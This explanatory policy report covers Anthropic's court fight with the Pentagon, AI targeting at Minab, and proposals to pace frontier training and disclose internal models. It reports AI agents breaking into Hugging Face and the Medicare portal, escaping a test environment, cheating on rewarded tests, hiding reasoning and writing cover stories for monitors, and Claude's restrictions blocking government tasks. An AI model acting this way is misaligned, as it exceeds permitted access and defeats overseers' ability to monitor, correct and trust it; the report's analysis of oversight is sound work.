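The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was much narrower. It excluded the company from supplying products for national security systems. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of them were unaffected. Government lawyers later conceded that military contractors could use Claude for other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. By then more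 than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and it feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, leaving the Pentagon dependent on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The government did not rebut the evidence Anthropic gave the court that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. Michael also does not seem to have treated the company as a saboteur, since he wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the contract two days after the date on the memo.

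### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon made its designation under two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Whose sabotage it covers | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| What Anthropic challenged | The designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The designation |
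| Latest ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked all three measures on 26 March and ruled against them in August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The record contained no evidence that officials distrusted the company before the dispute reached the press, and they acted the day after Amodei's statement. Lin also found that Anthropic had no fair chance to respond beforehand and did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. She stressed that the Pentagon remains free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

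In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court took a different view of the evidence and the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A disagreement about an overseas military operation had also left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it. The court held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

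The California record suggests that some of this evidence is weak. One set of refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem. The military disagreement came from a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

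The broader wording of the second law helps explain why the government won in Washington. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary in key parts of the ruling when Congress had described quite different threats. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Vincent (2026) reports for the news site DefenseScoop that 17 former officials from both parties support a rehearing.

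The court had not decided by 20 November. On that date, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, noting that it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

For now, the California ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its private dealings with military contractors. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts. Reuters called that ruling a victory for Trump in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had already expected to move all its classified AI work off Claude by that month.

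### The case for the elected government

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but neither can dismiss Amodei. The law already limits what soldiers and spies may do, and a company that adds its own limits puts its executives' judgement above that of the people the public chose to decide.

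Commanders also need to know that their equipment will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. If ten suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, an officer planning an operation would have to check all ten lists.

Michael's best example comes from a meeting in December 2025, where he says Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. That would be unworkable with missiles on the way, and it would give a private executive a say in a particular battle. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms, but requiring the Pentagon to call for exceptions comes close to such a role.

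The argument is weaker on what counts as lawful. The government's own lawyers usually decide this first, often in secret, and the people under surveillance may never learn enough to challenge the decision. The limit on weapons may also have had little effect on the military so far, though officials could still reasonably object to it in principle. As of April 2026, there was no public sign that the military was using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service.

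Democratic control of the military doesn't require every company to sell to it on the terms it sets. Even Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline to do business with it.

### The case for the supplier's refusal

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. A developer knows a lot about how its model fails, and a manufacturer that thinks its product is unsafe for some purpose should say so. This reason could stop applying as models improve. Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", so his objection was to using them now. Anthropic's claim about reliability can also be tested, because the Pentagon and its cloud providers already evaluate each Claude model before approving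 it for operations, and they could publish or share evidence that Anthropic was wrong.

Amodei's objection to mass surveillance was more about law and values. He told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records, too many for any staff to read, and use a model to turn them into a profile of every citizen. Better technology would make this objection stronger. But Anthropic was filling a gap in the law with its own judgement, and the public had no more say in that judgement than in a secret legal opinion.

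Anthropic could deny the military Claude, but it could not stop the military from using a rival's model, so Hegseth's word "veto" is an exaggeration. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military switch, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A refusal would be much more like a veto if only one company could supply the capability, and a government might then have a stronger claim to compel that company to supply it.

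OpenAI's deal also shows that one company's refusal does little to protect the public, because a use that is dangerous with one company's model is also dangerous with another's. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in the OpenAI deal were "safety theater", but he was criticising a competitor and outsiders could not check his claim.

### The case for Congress

Congress could set the same limits for every supplier and for the Pentagon itself. Its members are elected, which answers Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives. It could also debate the rules before officials need them in a crisis.

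A Pentagon directive, which the Congressional Research Service explains, contains much of the current policy on autonomous weapons. It does not ban them, but it requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean deciding to launch a weapon that then chooses its own targets. The Pentagon can change the directive, but it must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days and explain why. It must also report to them every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. As of April 2026, Congress had passed no law on the military's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be.

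Congress could write the directive into law, require more notifications, or refuse to fund particular uses. It is in a better position than Anthropic to settle the surveillance question, which is mostly about what the law should allow. Setting a reliability standard for weapons is harder, because a statute can go out of date within a year of a new model's release. Congress might require the Pentagon to pass independent tests and leave the details to specialists.

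Even a good law would leave some of the dispute unresolved. Congress might permit a use that a supplier still considers wrong, and it would then have to decide whether the government could compel the supplier to allow that use or could only buy from another company. Congress also acts slowly. It had set no such limits when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after the ban on Anthropic.

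### Maven and the school in Minab

Claude was reportedly running in Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, when the Iran war began. Trump's phase-out period let the Pentagon keep using Claude. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

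Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

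Amodei also said in June, according to The Next Web, that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. His claim not to know is believable, because Lin's court found that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Because he did not know, his assurance about human decisions describes how the system is supposed to work and is not evidence of what happened at Minab.

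Nobody has established publicly whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether Claude handled any of the information about it, or how carefully a person checked the result. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many officers can work at once, and they may have approved some targets long before the war, so the rate alone doesn't prove they were careless. Palantir's statement is also inconclusive, because software can work as designed and still present an old record so convincingly that an officer doesn't question it.

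Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have prevented the strike if a person approved the target. The Pentagon classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that a human operator has selected. The contract dispute was about machines that choose targets alone, but the deaths at Minab raise the question of how much a model may influence a person who chooses them.

### Who needs to know what

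Legislators need the most detail. To judge the Minab strike, the relevant committees would need Maven's logs, the age of the intelligence, the warnings and who received them, and how long officers spent on the target. They would also need error rates for many strikes, with and without AI, because they cannot tell from a single disaster whether Maven makes such mistakes more or less likely. The yearly report on autonomous weapons may include none of this if the Pentagon counts Maven as a tool for human decisions.

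Anthropic needs to know which tasks the military gives Claude, how often Claude gets them wrong and whether officers rely on it too heavily. Without this information, the company cannot correct faults or tell whether the Pentagon is keeping to the contract. It would rarely need to know the location of a target. It also has a Top Secret facility clearance, so a few cleared employees could study the failures in confidence. But Michael's memo counted an executive's question about a military operation as evidence against the company, and other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to ask such questions.

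The public needs to know whether AI contributed to civilian deaths, what checks a person must make before approving a target, and what the Pentagon has changed since. It does not need live targeting data. The families in Minab, who are neither Anthropic's customers nor American voters, have the strongest claim to an explanation.

### The government as buyer and overseer

The military, as a customer, wants powerful models with few restrictions, but the government is also supposed to oversee those models, checking whether they are safe and whether anyone is misusing them. In the Minab case, the Pentagon is investigating a system that it bought, used and has reason to defend. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar conflict of interest when a developer judges whether its own product is too risky to sell.

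Buying Claude lets the government test how it performs in military work, which no outside evaluator can do, and legislators could make good use of the results. The NSA is in an even more awkward position. News reports in April said that it had begun using Mythos, and under the June executive order its director decides which models are dangerous enough for special review. An agency that wants a hacking tool for itself may be reluctant to find fault with it, or eager to restrict who else can have it.

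The government's two roles also led it to judge Anthropic in contradictory ways. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May, government lawyers defended the designation in court while officials were working out how to adopt Mythos against cyber threats. The government gave Lin no evidence explaining the difference, though officials might sensibly trust a company's product for one purpose and not another. The dispute also cast doubt on the motive for the June export controls.

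An ordinary customer who dislikes a contract can go elsewhere, but Hegseth could also threaten to cut off the company's other customers. Lin called this an exercise of sovereign rather than contractual power. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people who work in AI warned that such penalties discourage professionals from discussing the technology's dangers openly. That would deprive the government of warnings it needs to oversee the technology. A developer that depends on military contracts has a reason to keep its doubts about a model's reliability to itself, and the Washington ruling, if it stands, strengthens that reason.

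Congress could reduce the conflict by assigning people who do not buy or use the systems to investigate serious AI failures. One candidate is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It would need access to Maven's logs, the right to publish an unclassified summary of its findings, and staff with security clearances.

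## Proposals to limit training and disclose internal use

Government testers in Britain and the United States usually examine a model shortly before its developer releases it. That is too late to prevent harm during training or internal use, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal. In 2026, two members of Congress, OpenAI's leaders and employees of the leading developers proposed limits that would apply earlier, but none is binding yet.

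### What a release check misses

Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI never intended to release the internal research model that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Testers who waited for a release would therefore never have tested it.

Companies also use their newest models to build the next ones. Anthropic says that by June, Claude was writing the large majority of the code added to the company's own systems. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that a faulty or compromised model used this way could insert vulnerabilities into code, distort safety research or poison the training data of its successors. Someone who tested only the successor might miss the fault and would have trouble tracing it to its source.

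A company's own checks before internal use can be brief. Anthropic spent 24 hours testing the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before letting staff use the model widely. Thieves can also steal a model as soon as it exists, whether or not the company plans to sell it.

### Models that staff think are too dangerous to release

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her about unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

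The sources described reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, as one cause. A model rewarded for passing a test may learn to cheat on it, and more capable models are better at cheating. They also said monitoring was getting harder because the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a cover story for the monitor.

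OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean dozens of people or thousands. But their claim about the models' power has good support. On 4 December Anthropic published a chart that included three unreleased models. The latest, from November, scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Outsiders have much less evidence on whether the companies can contain these models.

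Some insiders favor keeping future frontier models inside the companies and selling only products built on them. Fewer customers could then misuse the models, but only the developer could study them, and voluntary pre-release testing would not apply because the models would not be released.

### Who would decide

On 28 July 2026, employees of several developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures a day later, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 withheld their names, according to akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

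The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development across the industry. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or say who should decide when to use the tools. Jason Wolfe, a signatory from OpenAI, wrote separately that the decision should be democratic and that the public first needs to know much more about training and internal use. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the letter was far too mild about the danger.

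OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On 22 November he proposed that developers agree on common limits and commit not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard.

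Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence (AI that surpasses people) may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far AI should go. However, Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Unless somebody fills those gaps, the companies would decide how far AI should go.

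In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a published milestone would give critics something definite to hold the companies to. But the companies could still avoid the limit if they can move it whenever they agree to.

On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic would limit itself in two ways (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The company would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, though Anthropic alone decides whether to keep either promise.

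The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have Congress set limits on AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) that the bill would apply to systems already in use. That month, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

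The narrower ban would cover the kind of internal work that a release check misses, but it would be hard to draft. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so legislators would have to specify how much of the work a model may do before the company breaks the law.

### How perplexity works

Pachocki suggests using perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). To measure perplexity, researchers then test the model on text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next.

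Suppose the text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplied together, these make 1/256. Perplexity is the inverse of their geometric mean:

perplexity = (1/256)^(−1/4) = 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. In base 2, the first model's loss is 2 and the second's is 1.

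Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would set a minimum score. For example, developers might agree not to train any model to a perplexity below 3 on a particular text until they had shown that they could monitor models at that level.

Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the measure has stayed useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. The measure also captures progress that a limit on computing power would miss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often far fewer, according to 机器之心. That number of operations is California's threshold for a frontier model. If McCandlish included all the fine-tuning that California counts, some of the world's most capable models fall outside the state's law.

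Companies cannot yet compare their scores directly. If another model split the same text into eight tokens and gave the whole text the same probability of 1/256, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 4, although it predicted the text no better. Researchers can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they also need to test the models on the same text. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news site, OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, so outsiders can compare only how steeply the two companies' losses are falling.

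### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures going back to 2023. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and offers to work on shared measures, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage reproduces some of his figures for OpenAI's models, with scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses.

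| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

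Second, a developer can shift a model's score by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an absurd example of how easy this could be. A developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary English badly, so it might comply with the limit.

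Third, companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Mills's sources blame for teaching models to cheat. Lorica notes that Anthropic also warns that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train. They might then make a larger jump once the limit rose.

These objections rule out perplexity as the only limit, but Pachocki wrote of "perplexity and other measurements" and acknowledged that perplexity does not capture progress after pretraining. Larsen's group thinks a perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other ways to slow development. The group also considers it harder to game than a requirement that companies write a convincing safety case, because it at least involves a definite number.

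Kaplan would combine measures of a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last measure matters most for recursive self-improvement, but Anthropic would have to share more than it let METR publish in November before anyone could enforce a limit based on it.

### What to disclose about internal models

Anyone who sets a limit needs to know which models companies have and how they use them. Existing laws do not specify which facts a company must report, even when they require confidential summaries of internal use, as California's SB 53 does. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose a list of facts to report, in four categories. It covers every model used for sensitive work inside the company, such as research or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model. This is sensible because an AI agent with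 access to training systems can do the same damage whether or not the public can use it.

For most items, they recommend a general account for the public and the sensitive details for regulators or trusted evaluators. They leave the exact division to developers for now, but their suggestions lead to roughly this split:

| Category | For the public | Only for regulators and trusted evaluators |
|---|---|---|
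| Capabilities | Test scores and broad differences from public models; a model's relation to earlier ones, after a short delay | Exact shares of computing power; plans for new models |
| Usage | Kinds of task, such as programming or making training data | Where models work in the training process, and how long they run without supervision |
| Mitigations | Methods for training good behaviour, and an outline of the safeguards | How monitors work, and weaknesses found in tests |
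| Governance | Forbidden uses, and how staff can raise concerns | Which employees have access, and details of audits |

Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. If they cannot provide everything, Charnock's group would have them start with four items: how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones; what safeguards apply to the internal models; what bad behaviour the company looks for and how it plans to respond; and what share of changes to the training process is reviewed by a human expert.

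The proportion that humans review may be the most revealing of these, but the paper suggests it might belong in private reports because it could raise safety concerns. The case for publishing a rounded figure is stronger. If the figure fell from 80% to 20% in a year, voters would learn that people were giving up supervision of how the company builds its models, and hackers would learn almost nothing useful. Rivals might respond by automating faster, a risk the paper raises about figures on computing power. A short delay before publication would reduce that risk but not remove it.

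A company could also send in a false or incomplete report. Charnock and colleagues think the incentive to mislead is weak because a written record can be used against the company later. But the record deters only companies that expect someone to discover the truth. Evaluators embedded in the company could compare its reports with its logs, and regulators could ask employees questions in confidence.

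### The NSA's request on cryptography

A government can also try to influence research before there is a model to release. The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and restrict further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026).

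On 5 December the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026). While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said that the public faced no immediate threat. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

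Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026). At least one other government could therefore judge the finding, but the public had to rely on that government's assessment.

The NSA has good reason to want secrecy, because nobody could take back a published method for breaking encryption, and banks and hospitals need time to replace vulnerable systems. But the agency could also use an unrepaired weakness to intercept foreign communications. If all the research went through a small team working with the NSA, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the agency was protecting the public or keeping a tool for itself.

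The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. The two companies' separate discoveries support that point. A pause at both would not stop a third developer from finding the same weaknesses, though it might delay their publication.

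### Enforcing a limit

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why companies want help from governments. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but it gains by continuing no matter what its rivals do. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, pointed out that an agreement among the companies alone could also break antitrust law.

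Individual companies can still slow down somewhat. OpenAI says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that this hurt its competitive position. The same month, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training but were also said to be working on more powerful models. Without access, outsiders cannot tell how complete such a pause is.

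Inspectors could verify part of a perplexity limit fairly easily. A neutral evaluator could keep the test text secret and run each company's model on it at the company's offices. The evaluator would still miss any model the company did not disclose. To find undisclosed models, inspectors would have to monitor data centres. This will probably get harder if McCandlish's figure is right, because training runs that need less computing power are easier to hide.

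Competition from China is a strong objection to a long halt by American companies alone. The security experts who defended Fable 5 in June said Chinese models were only months behind, so the United States could lose its lead during a year's halt. Anthropic's six-week delay carries much less risk. For anything longer, some experts Nolan cites want a treaty like those for nuclear arms control, with the same constraints and inspections for each side. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI and signed the letter, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough at first. Both governments would have to let inspectors near some of their most closely guarded technology, and neither has much reason to trust the other.

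The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists regulatory capture, the risk that established companies may shape rules to suit themselves, among the criticisms of the July letter. A common ceiling would in some ways disadvantage the leaders, because it would hold them back while others caught up, but they could benefit from influencing where it was set. OpenAI and Anthropic already have unreleased models well beyond their public ones. If they helped set the first limit just above those models, they could keep using them for research while smaller rivals had to prove that their safeguards were adequate. Large companies can also afford far more safety tests.

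A regulator that set the first limit itself and counted internal models would remove much of that advantage. The regulator would need technical staff and would still get much of its information from the companies. In the meantime, legislators could require the four priority disclosures without choosing a metric or waiting for a treaty, and no company would have to stop training to comply.
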